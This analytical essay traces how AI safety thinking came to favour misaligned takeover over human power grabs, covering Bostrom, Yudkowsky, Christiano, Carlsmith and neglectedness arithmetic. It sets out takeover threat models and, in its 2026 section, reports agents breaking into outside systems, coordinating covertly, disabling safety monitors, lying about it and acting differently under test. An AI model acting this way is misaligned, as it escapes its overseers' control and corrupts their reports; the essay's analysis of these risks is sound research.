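The first two premises don't require the winner to be an AI with goals of its own. If a fast takeoff gives one system control of the world and that system obeys someone, that person controls the world.

Bostrom described a human power grab, without using the term, about twenty years before 80,000 Hours moved the subject near the top of its list. His examples of a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* include a world dictatorship as well as a superintelligent machine. He also describes a state, an elite group or an individual gaining a decisive lead through superintelligence or nanotechnology, and using it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous amounts of resources.

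*Superintelligence* explains why an AI system might be better than a human organisation at keeping a lead. The parts of an AI needn't have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so there are no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. The book makes this point about an AI pursuing its own secret plans, but the same advantage would help a dictator's secret plans just as much.

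### Bostrom's two agency problems

When Bostrom turned to solutions, he divided the problem into two principal–agent problems. Economists use this term for cases in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ, as when a homeowner sells through an estate agent.

Bostrom distinguishes two problems and calls only the second the control problem. The first is between a project's sponsor and its developers. For example, a government that pays for a superintelligence might worry that the programmers will sabotage it or make it serve their own interests. The second is between the project and the AI itself, which may not do what the project wants.

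Bostrom concentrates on the control problem because it is new. Sponsors of a project already know how to deal with disloyal employees. They can check people's backgrounds, track every change to the code and have several independent teams audit the work. In comparing the two problems, Bostrom lists "Standard management techniques apply" under the problem of disloyal employees and "New techniques needed" under the control problem. He warns that a project in a close race may skimp on safeguards against disloyalty, with potentially catastrophic results. But the chapter then moves on to ways of confining, weakening, rewarding and monitoring a superintelligence.

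This division leaves out the most obvious human power grab, by a sponsor who wants to rule everyone else. The first problem covers a developer who betrays the sponsor, such as an engineer who builds in a secret loyalty. Bostrom allows the sponsor to be anything from a single person to humanity as a whole. Solving both problems is good news if the sponsor is humanity, but if it is one ambitious person, that person gets loyal engineers and a loyal superintelligence.

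The standard techniques may also stop working as AI improves. They depend on some human staff noticing a problem and reporting it, and a project head like Reeves in Davidson's story could replace those staff with AI systems. The first problem would then need new techniques too.

Readers tended to follow Bostrom's division. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, called the first problem a standard one that might cause difficulties but "nothing too unusual", and spent the rest of the summary on the second. The summary and suggested research topics in *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the book, are also almost all about controlling the AI. A political scientist objected in the comments that people kept writing "we" and "us", as though one sensible group would build the system. The commenter expected rival states and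 competing security agencies, some more careful than others, and thought discussions risked becoming "fairy tales" if they ignored them.

### Yudkowsky and the fight over the first system

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. He wanted to give people no reason to fight over who built the first superintelligence. The programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", would get no more say than anyone else because they didn't deserve it.

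Yudkowsky tested the idea on a deliberately awkward case, a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He wouldn't listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so the best they can do is ask him to look beyond his own current opinions and take everyone's wishes into account. They should then follow the same advice themselves. If every team reasoned like this, it would matter much less which one finished first.

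This takes away the prize, but only if the builders agree to give it up. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. He filters out "all the AI projects run by Dennises" before asking whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight about. The proposal gives well-meaning builders a way to avoid becoming dictators by accident, but it has no way of stopping someone like Dennis.

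### Likelier, or only newer?

Did these writers focus on takeover because they thought it more likely than a human power grab, or because it was the new and unsolved problem?

Bostrom focused on the control problem mostly because it needed new techniques. He does argue that existential catastrophe is the likely default if nobody solves it, which is a claim about probability. But when he compares the two agency problems, he never estimates which one is more likely to end in disaster. The need for new techniques is a good reason for a researcher to choose a subject, but old problems can also be very likely, as with coups, which still happen after centuries of study.

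Asked about terrorists building an AI, Yudkowsky answered that well-meaning academic and corporate researchers were "far more likely to do it first", and that the outcome would be the same. He argued more generally that a builder's intentions don't matter until someone solves the technical problem of making an AI follow them. Someone who wants to use an AI to rule the world, for example, can only succeed if it obeys him. Yudkowsky also thought that people careless enough to make terrible choices about an AI's values would usually be too careless to get the engineering right.

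How strong this is depends on how hard it is to make an AI obey. Suppose that there will be a singleton, that a disobedient AI always takes over, and that half of all builders with an obedient AI would use it to seize power:

| Chance that the AI obeys its builders | Misaligned takeover | Human power grab |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |

If the chance that the AI obeys its builder is 10%, Yudkowsky is clearly right to worry about takeover first. Above about 67%, a power grab by the builder becomes more likely than takeover. If only one successful builder in ten would seize power, that threshold rises to 91%. Yudkowsky's point about carelessness is a reason to assume a low chance of obedience, but it is weaker when an ambitious sponsor can hire careful engineers. Every row of the table assumes a fast takeoff and a singleton, so which risk is more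 likely depends on how hard alignment is and who the builders are.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter begins from the observation that few people would destroy the world on purpose, so the main worry should be someone destroying it by mistake. This reasoning holds for extinction but not for power grabs, because quite a lot of people have wanted to rule.

The same chapter gives reasons to work on takeover even if it is no likelier than a power grab. Yudkowsky thought that plans for a slow takeoff would fail disastrously if there were a sharp jump, whereas preparing for a sharp jump would do little harm if progress was slow. This is a reason to plan for a fast takeoff even if its odds are modest. He also thought that raising a hundred million dollars for a technical project would be vastly easier than achieving global political change. If the first superintelligence decides everything, one careful project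 could be enough, provided it finishes first. In January 2006, he looked for major works on the subject to cite and found none.

In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that arguing about politics feels like progress and distracts people from the technical work. The Singularity Institute built its mission around that work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, presented the control problem as the one that needed new ideas. He gave more attention to the political challenges of superintelligence in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), written with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn.

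## How the case for takeover was rebuilt without the original premises

In the late 2010s, many people in the field stopped expecting the sudden jump in AI capability that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had based their arguments on, but misaligned takeover remained central to the field's work. This makes the worry about takeover a good test case for path dependence, where a belief outlives the reasons that first supported it. Either people had found better reasons for the worry, or they had kept the conclusion and then looked for reasons to support it.

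### Doubts from inside the field

Some of the sharpest doubts came from people who worked on AI risk. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Garfinkel (2018) said that most of the published case came from *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. He said it usually described the same scenario, in which a single AI system leaps ahead, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended.

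Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, saw no clear reason to expect one system to leap ahead like this. He also thought the scenario had the order wrong, since machine learning researchers choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable as it trains. And he doubted that human wishes were too subtle for a machine to learn, because machine learning already worked for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter.

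Language models have since proved him right on that last point, at least about understanding. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Garfinkel still thought AI safety was worth working on, because some of the risks were plausible and hardly anyone was studying them. He was more worried about what he called "justification drift". He said that if the community's interest in AI stayed constant while its reasons kept changing, people should treat that as a "check engine light", a possible sign of motivated reasoning.

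Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), worked out how much of Bostrom's case depended on the jump. He found three claims that did:

- One system can dominate the world only if it is far ahead of every other system.
- People get no chance to learn by trial and error only if there is no long period with weaker systems to practise on.
- A treacherous turn takes everyone by surprise only if no weaker system has already tried to deceive people and failed.

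Without the jump, all three become much less certain, and so does Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski noticed that people had already moved to other arguments, most of them less detailed than Bostrom's. Some still saw misalignment as the danger but no longer relied on the jump. Others had turned to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values.

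One reader objected that many people who worried about a jump had never thought it likely. They might have put the probability well below 50% and still considered a jump worth preparing for. Someone who lowers her estimate from 30% to 15% has half as much reason to worry about a jump, but she may not need to change what she works on.

### Takeover without a sudden jump

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that catastrophe probably wouldn't look like one malicious system surprising its makers, and described two slower routes. Two scenarios in the 2020 survey come from this piece.

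Part 1 starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. As AI systems make more of the decisions, society increasingly pursues the measurable goals instead of the real ones. Automated policing hides its failures and suppresses complaints, while automated companies manipulate customers and regulators. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for them to fix, and human reasoning loses its influence without a clear moment when things went wrong.

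Part 2 is the one that ends in takeover. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. Some of the systems that score well may be seeking influence, and doing good work because it gets them more responsibility. Testers can't easily weed them out, because a test for trustworthy behaviour also rewards systems that only act trustworthy. So these systems spread through companies, governments and armies, where they do useful work.

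Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes some automated systems fail, and their failures set off others. Once humans can no longer recover from such a cascade, the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave. The machines might ignore an order from military leaders.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce systems like this. He also saw a reason for hope in the fact that training changes systems gradually, and so might give them roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to fake having them. He thought a fast takeoff would make everything worse, but he was "scared even if we have several years".

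A reader of Adamczewski's post explained how the argument had changed. In Bostrom's version, the gap that matters is between the best AI system and the second best, whereas in Christiano's it is between AI systems and humans. That second gap can open slowly, with thousands of systems surpassing humans. The same reader doubted that slow progress would let people fix the problem while the systems are still weak, because an early system could be visibly misaligned, hard to repair and still useful enough to deploy.

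Carlsmith turned this worry into a full argument in 2021. The argument's six steps rely on the pressure to deploy systems that seem to work and on the difficulty of correcting them afterwards. They don't assume any of the five kinds of dramatic takeoff he distinguished: one that is fast, one that breaks with past trends, one that leaves a single actor far ahead, one driven by AI feedback loops, or one in which a particular system improves itself.

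He illustrates the pressure by imagining scientists who breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic or a close Senate race, somebody would want to give them more influence outside the laboratory. Anyone who refused would lose ground to rivals who didn't, and sooner or later some of the chimps would find a chance to take power.

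Carlsmith expected weak systems to misbehave first, in ways that people could catch. They might lie, break out of contained environments or get resources without permission. He called these incidents warning shots and doubted they would be enough for people to correct the problem. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that developers can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so warning shots may become rarer while the problem remains.

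| Founding texts | Christiano's Part 2 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself very quickly | Makes things worse, but isn't required | Not assumed |
| The first system dominates | Many systems fail together | Not assumed |
| An intelligent system could have almost any goal | Training may favour systems that seek influence | Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that only look safe |
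| Almost any goal gives reasons to seek power | Kept | Kept |

Carlsmith later noted that another assumption behind the classic arguments was that an AI system could take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes. He admitted that his own report had also said too little about what a system would consider before trying.

A simplified version of his reasoning shows why this matters. Suppose a system gets value *B* from behaving well, *S* from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. If its chance of success is *p*, a takeover attempt is the better bet only when

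*p* × *S* > *B*, or equally *S* ÷ *B* > 1 ÷ *p*.

With a 99% chance of success, a successful takeover needs to be only about 1% better for the system than behaving well to be worth attempting. With a 50% chance it needs to be twice as good, and with a 10% chance ten times as good. Almost any unfulfilled ambition could make takeover 1% better, but far fewer could make it ten times better. The number of routes to takeover also matters, because a trained aversion to lying may stop a system that can win only by lying but is less likely to stop one that has a hundred other routes.

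Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump in capabilities weakens the argument. When progress is gradual, the first capable systems can't take over easily, and there is less reason to expect them to try. Carlsmith thinks people could use those systems to improve alignment research and security before stronger ones arrive. The rebuilt case still depends on takeover becoming feasible at some point, perhaps for many systems acting together.

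Some people never thought the original case needed rebuilding. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept most of it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They still argue that a superintelligence would have goals nobody intended, would have uses for the resources humans depend on, and would win a conflict with humans. Their main update is that AI systems now get their goals through training instead of having developers write them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes the goals even harder to get right.

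MIRI's *The Problem* reaches the same conclusion about superintelligence built with anything like today's methods: "the expected outcome is human extinction". Garfinkel's warning about drift hardly applies here, since the conclusion and most of the reasons for it are unchanged. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to dispute the premises themselves.

### Convergence or drift?

Ngo raised the possibility of drift in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), which he wrote after a conference where people gave very different reasons for the same concern. He counted at least six distinct arguments and called their variety weak evidence against their quality. But he also relayed another researcher Beth Barnes's point that people who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one could have had several unrelated reasons and still been right to worry.

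How much the newer arguments add depends on whether they are independent of the old one. Suppose a convincing argument for takeover risk is three times as likely to turn up if takeover is a serious danger as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, one such argument raises the probability to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. But if people who already believed the conclusion would have come up with the second argument either way, the probability stays at 75%.

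The replacement arguments don't look very independent of the original one. Ngo wrote in the same post that most of the six arguments "originate from or build on" the one by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013 from someone at Bostrom's institute, and read *Superintelligence* afterwards. Christiano said none of the concerns in his 2019 essay were new.

It is hard to find anyone who reached the conclusion without the founding texts. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, but he barely argued for it. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he began warning the public about takeover in 2023, but by then the argument was famous.

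The reaction outside the field doesn't settle the matter either. Garfinkel said many AI researchers, perhaps most, found the argument implausible when they heard it summarised. But *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply to his talk, complained that the field had no good critics. Sceptics in machine learning thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they saw no point in answering them in detail.

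Ngo later came to see most of the arguments about misalignment as facets of a single argument, which he called the "second species" argument. It says that AI systems could end up with the kind of power over humans that humans have over other animals. Carlsmith likewise wrote that for him and various people he knew, the basic argument had stayed fairly constant. An early advocate of AI safety told Ngo that many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the start, and that early advocates had also expected competition among many AI systems to end badly.

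This is a fair answer to the charge of drift, since people who have had the same reason all along haven't switched. It also means we shouldn't count Christiano's and Carlsmith's arguments as separate confirmations of Bostrom's.

### Whether estimates moved

Someone who worried about takeover because they expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities should worry less once they stop expecting one. Something like this seems to have happened in the 2020 survey, where most respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. But if they moved that probability to Part 2 of Christiano's essay, which also describes a takeover, rather than to war or misuse, their overall estimate for takeover did not fall.

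In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling a few years earlier that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem and that advanced AI would probably arrive suddenly. People had wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long. He thought that average views had since become calmer and concerns more varied. He felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", because the arguments that changed people's minds could have appeared a decade earlier, and some of them had.

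One person who replied disputed this account. They thought few people had changed their minds, and the average view had shifted mainly because younger people with different views had joined. Another researcher's experience matched Garfinkel's. The disagreement matters because new arrivals can change a field's average view even if nobody in it responds to evidence.

Christiano has said that one could cut almost every point from his talk on how takeover might happen and still have some risk left. He added in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that each factor made the situation a little worse. The second remark matters because well-supported and unfalsifiable beliefs can both survive the loss of a premise, but only a well-supported belief should weaken with each loss.

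By that standard, the charge of drift seems about half right. People became less confident in the jump and began to worry about more things, which would be unlikely if their views were dogma. But the replacement arguments came largely from people who already knew the founding texts, and they worked out new routes to takeover years before anyone studied AI-enabled coups as closely.

### What AI systems did in 2026

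The behaviour of real AI systems is better evidence than what anyone has read. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now thought it had trusted those statements too much.

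Investigators reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger hints made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the same outputs came from a real system when they saw them without the earlier history. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

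Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Two incidents at OpenAI look worse on coordination and evading oversight. In July, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices to study the incident.

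The other disclosure, in October, covered two agents that had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. The second removed its monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI said it didn't know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

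These incidents closely resemble the warning shots that Carlsmith described in 2021. They also fit the gradual versions of the argument better than the original version. A pure treacherous turn would have come without warning, but people in 2026 saw a series of clumsy failures and had time to study them.

They could also try to fix them. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is real progress if the newer models are safer, but Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the result because the models recognised that they were in a simulation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano made the related point that AI systems can notice a test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the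 evaluator wants.

The incidents are strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably make AI systems behave as intended, but weaker evidence for takeover. In Anthropic's cases, as far as anyone could tell, the models were only trying to finish an exercise. None of the incidents came close to causing the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step, let alone a permanent loss of control.

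Their effect on takeover's share of the risk is even harder to judge. AI systems that ignore their makers' intentions would be poor tools for a dictator, which suggests a larger share for takeover. But Anthropic's models stuck to their assigned task well past the point where they should have stopped, a trait that might make a robot army more useful to a president planning a coup.

### The return of the fast takeoff

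Recent progress has revived part of the founding case. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year. The tasks are mostly in software, and we can't infer a system's goals from growth in task length. This growth is also much slower than Bostrom's takeoff of hours, days or weeks. But it leaves far less time for trial and error than people imagined when they spoke of gradual progress.

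That month Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't require a single dominant system.

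Christiano also put the risk of takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

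If the one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, and only an AI that powerful could take over, then he thinks such an AI, if it appears, has about a 30% chance of taking over within the year (10 ÷ 33). So even he doesn't assume that an AI able to take over will do so.

In 2019 Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotyped picture he was arguing against. By 2026 he was telling Patel that an intelligence explosion might be close, and urging AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He put more weight on takeover as the evidence for a fast takeoff grew, which is reasonable if his estimate depends on takeoff speed. But he helped build the modern case for takeover, so his agreement with it isn't independent confirmation.

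Like Carlsmith's estimate, these figures leave out human power grabs, so they don't show how the two risks compare. An AI takeover and a human power grab may be hard to tell apart, even during a crisis. Gibbs reports his warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and play governments and companies off against each other, so that a person on the street couldn't tell whether AI was the cause or people were abusing it.

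## Neglectedness, and how it can slip into a probability

The shortage of alignment researchers in the 2010s was a good reason to become one, but it wasn't evidence about how likely takeover was. It could still have distorted the field's estimates if people confused the need for more researchers with the likelihood of disaster.

### Where the next worker should go

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, developed this framework around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned it into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* presents the formula as three factors that multiply to give the good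 done by one extra person:

- Importance is the good done by solving the whole problem.
- Tractability is the fraction of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one extra person brings.

For a risk, importance is the probability *p* multiplied by the severity *s*. If *x* people already work on it, one more person increases the effort by 1/*x*. With *t* for tractability, this gives

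value of one more worker = *p* × *s* × *t* ÷ *x*.

The formula assumes that *t* stays the same as a field grows, so going from 10 workers to 100 achieves as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The total benefit rises with the logarithm of effort. It equals *p* × *s* × *t* × ln(*x*) plus a constant, and its slope is *p* × *s* × *t* ÷ *x*.

Cotton-Barratt thinks many fields behave roughly like this because they contain many separate problems and people solve the easier ones first. One of his examples is drug research, where spending has grown exponentially but the rate of new approvals in the United States has stayed fairly steady.

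Now take two risks that are equally severe and equally tractable. Only the comparison matters, so we can set *s* and *t* to 1:

| | Probability | Workers | Value of the next worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10% | 1,000 | 0.10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001 |
| Risk B | 3% | 30 | 0.03 ÷ 30 = 0.001 |

Risk A is more than three times as likely as Risk B, but the next worker does ten times as much good on B. Another 270 people could join B before A became equally attractive, since 0.03 ÷ 300 is also 0.0001. So someone who tells every newcomer to work on B may still think A is the bigger danger.

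The answer is different if one person can assign all 1,030 workers from scratch. In the best division, moving a worker from one risk to the other gains nothing, so *p* × *s* × *t* ÷ *x* is the same for both, and the number of workers on each risk is proportional to *p* × *s* × *t*. With equal severity and tractability, the ratio is 10 to 3, or about 792 people on A and 238 on B. This division doesn't depend on how many people worked on each risk to begin with, so neglectedness matters only for deciding which way to move workers from the current division.

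This is why the 2022 essay *We can do better than argmax* recommends that a community put some people on its second- and third-ranked problems even if everyone agrees on the ranking.

Inferring people's beliefs from what they fund or work on is also risky. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* gives the example of Alice, one of ten managers who each invest $1 million of a shared fund. She wants the fund to hold 70% stocks and 30% bonds, but the other nine plan to buy only stocks. Her best move is to put her whole million into bonds, so anyone who saw only her purchases would wrongly conclude that she prefers bonds to stocks.

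A whole group's choices can mislead in the same way. A reader of that post imagined a fund with 100 managers, half of whom want only stocks and half of whom want an even split of stocks and bonds. If they all follow their own preferences, the fund holds 75% stocks. If the second half buy only bonds to offset the first half, it holds 50%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

### How far to trust the formula

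The results change if returns aren't logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher at the very start of a field, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found returns closer to a square root in young fields. With square-root returns, B's advantage for the next worker shrinks from 10 times to about 1.7 times. The best overall division of effort also changes, from 10:3 to about 11:1, because effort should then be proportional to the square of *p* × *s* × *t*.

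So someone who thinks takeover is only about three times as likely as a power grab could, in principle, defend putting eleven times as much effort into preventing takeover. The gap between the field's effort and its stated probabilities doesn't prove anyone made a mistake. But the defence is weak, because Wagner-Döbler counted leading contributors to a field, and Cotton-Barratt isn't sure how well that measures progress.

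Neglect can also be a sign that there is little to do in a field. Neglected problems would usually be good ones to enter if people chose their work at random, but most people choose with at least some thought, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) points out. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and treats neglect as a good sign only if others have bad reasons for neglecting the problem.

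How neglected an area looks also depends on whose effort one counts. A reader of the post about Alice had been considering work to safeguard democracy, which looked almost empty if one counted only effective altruists but was a very large and well-funded area overall.

Power grabs raise the same difficulty. Few people work on AI-enabled power concentration, but judges, journalists and election officials help to prevent coups in general. In the 2010s, a newcomer could reasonably have thought that plenty of specialists already worked on coups and almost none worked on alignment. 80,000 Hours suggests counting only people who work on a problem directly, and giving it a lower tractability score if others are making progress on it indirectly. That is sensible, but the hard part is then guessing how much to lower the tractability score, rather than deciding whom to count.

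### Open Philanthropy's bet in 2016

Open Philanthropy probably made the most influential use of the framework in AI safety. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that Open Philanthropy would make AI one of its major priorities and commit more senior staff time to it that year than to any other cause. He gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years someone would build AI that changed the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

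He worried mainly about accidents, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, and misuse by authoritarians, terrorists or other people seeking power. Misaligned takeover is an extreme kind of accident, and a human power grab is a form of misuse.

Karnofsky chose to focus on accidents even though his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic one did "not have a high overall likelihood", given that he expected people to take measures against it. He thought it might still be likely enough to matter a great deal because the stakes were so high. He had heard very different opinions about the size of this risk and could imagine changing his own within a year or so.

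He called the potential damage from misuse "nearly limitless" and thought some of it could be permanent. But he gave no probability for it, and he didn't want misuse to dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it does with other powerful technologies. So we can't tell from his post which danger he thought was more likely.

Neglectedness does not explain a preference for accidents over misuse either, because Karnofsky thought both needed more people. He saw little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open questions, and he wanted more institutions to study policy, particularly ways to minimise misuse. He did think job losses from automation were somewhat less neglected, and counted that against working on them. He also considered them slower and less extreme.

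Accidents differed from misuse mostly in tractability. For accidents, Karnofsky could list technical problems that researchers might start on at once. One involved reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal. A system that plays Atari games can raise its score only by playing well, but a more capable system with access to the outside world might set its own reward sensor to the maximum and try to stop anyone from changing it back. It might appear safe in testing and do this only after deployment. Researchers could already look for designs that would pursue the real goal instead of the reward signal.

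He had only a preliminary feeling that useful work on misuse was possible, and he worried that it could backfire. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think about misuse, they would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might lead to premature regulation. He also expected technical work on accidents to help with misuse indirectly. If researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could turn to misuse, and if accidents proved hard to prevent, the technical work would be extremely valuable.

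In the formula, a risk with a modest *p* can still take priority if *t* is large and *x* is small. A funder who thought misuse was three times as likely as an accident would still prefer to fund work on accidents if that work was five times as tractable and everything else was equal.

Neglectedness explains well why a funder would choose AI over a crowded cause such as global health. It explains much less well why takeover got more attention than power grabs, because so few people worked on either. By 2025, the lack of people working on the risk of coups had become an argument for moving effort towards it.

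Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since described its concerns more evenly. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen list extreme misuse (including authoritarian control), loss of control, and changes too rapid for institutions to handle. They say few philanthropists were involved when the organisation began this work in 2015, and that it funded many people who disagreed about the nature of the risks. They don't say which of the three dangers is most likely.

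### How a priority could become a probability

Karnofsky kept his priorities separate from his probabilities, but the two are easy to confuse in conversation. If someone asks a researcher how worried she is about takeover, she might answer with how likely she thinks it is, how bad it would be, or how much the problem needs more people. If she means the last of these, her answer is closer to *p* × *s* × *t* ÷ *x* than to *p*.

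A researcher in 2012 might think takeover and misuse are equally likely, severe and tractable, but believe that 50 people work on takeover while 5,000 work on weapons control and other things that would help against misuse. By her estimates, one more worker would do 100 times as much good on takeover as on misuse. If she divides her worry in the same proportion, takeover gets 99% of it, rather than the 50% it would get based on probability alone.

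The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett was less prone to this confusion because they asked respondents what had caused a hypothetical catastrophe, not how worried they were. On average, respondents gave about equal shares to misaligned takeover and deliberate human action. If neglectedness had affected their answers as strongly as in the example, takeover would have received a much larger share.

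People can also count neglect twice when they use the framework deliberately. Someone might judge tractability by asking how much one more person could achieve, which already depends on how many people work on the problem. If she then divides by *x* again, Risk B in the earlier example looks 333 times as good as Risk A instead of ten times. 80,000 Hours warns that informal versions of the framework can lead to double counting. Counting neglect again under importance distorts the probability, for instance when someone thinks "nobody is dealing with this, so it must be a huge danger".

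Another distortion arises when only some risks have probability estimates. A neglected problem attracts a few researchers, who write scenarios and estimates for it, and it may soon be the only route to catastrophe with a well-known number. Readers may then assume that the other routes are unlikely. Even an accurate estimate can have this effect if, like Carlsmith's, it covers only takeover.

Estimates can also stay high because nobody has examined them properly. One member of the community has suggested that people might reasonably give a strange new danger something like a 10% chance of ending very badly when they first hear of it, and that much greater clarity would then make them less worried about nine times out of ten. People stay worried about dangers that are hard to analyse because they never get that clarity. A neglected danger could keep its high estimate in the same way. This may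 well have helped keep estimates of takeover high early on, but it explains them less well now that many people have spent years on the subject. Today it would apply better to AI-enabled coups.

Some numbers are thresholds for acting rather than forecasts. *The basic argument for AI safety* says that "even a 1% chance" of building, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would be a credible risk that deserves urgent attention. Someone who believed the real figure was 40% could make the same argument.

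One reader commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* found it helpful to distinguish conservative predictions from conservative decisions, but doubted that this explained people's different attitudes to AI. Someone who is conservative in both ways might leave a danger with little evidence behind it out of a forecast but still prepare for it.

Readers who mistake thresholds for forecasts will often think the writer is less worried than he is. A critic made this complaint in a discussion of Carlsmith's report. Karnofsky gave "at least 10%" for transformative AI without an upper figure, so readers saw only the lowest number he found reasonable. In 2017, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. The critic believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have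 given more than 10% for a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. Another participant doubted this and offered to bet on it. If the critic was right, advocacy made the published numbers for takeover too low.

### When neglect really does raise the odds

Neglect can legitimately raise a probability estimate, because a hazard is more likely to happen if nobody works on it. A good forecast should take into account how much work people will do. Karnofsky's estimate for accidents did, since he expected people to take precautions. Christiano's figure of nearly 50% for takeover within three years is conditional on AI companies taking no proactive steps. An estimate that assumes no precautions will be higher than one that expects them, but it isn't dishonest. A comparison between takeover and power grabs should make the same assumption about precautions for both.

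How much neglect matters depends on tractability, which 80,000 Hours measures by the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Going from 30 workers to 1,000 takes about five doublings. If each doubling solves 1% of what remains, a 10% risk falls only to about 9.5%. If each solves 10%, it falls to about 5.9%, below a 7% risk that nobody had worked on. So neglect can legitimately change which of two risks is more likely, but only if the work is quite effective.

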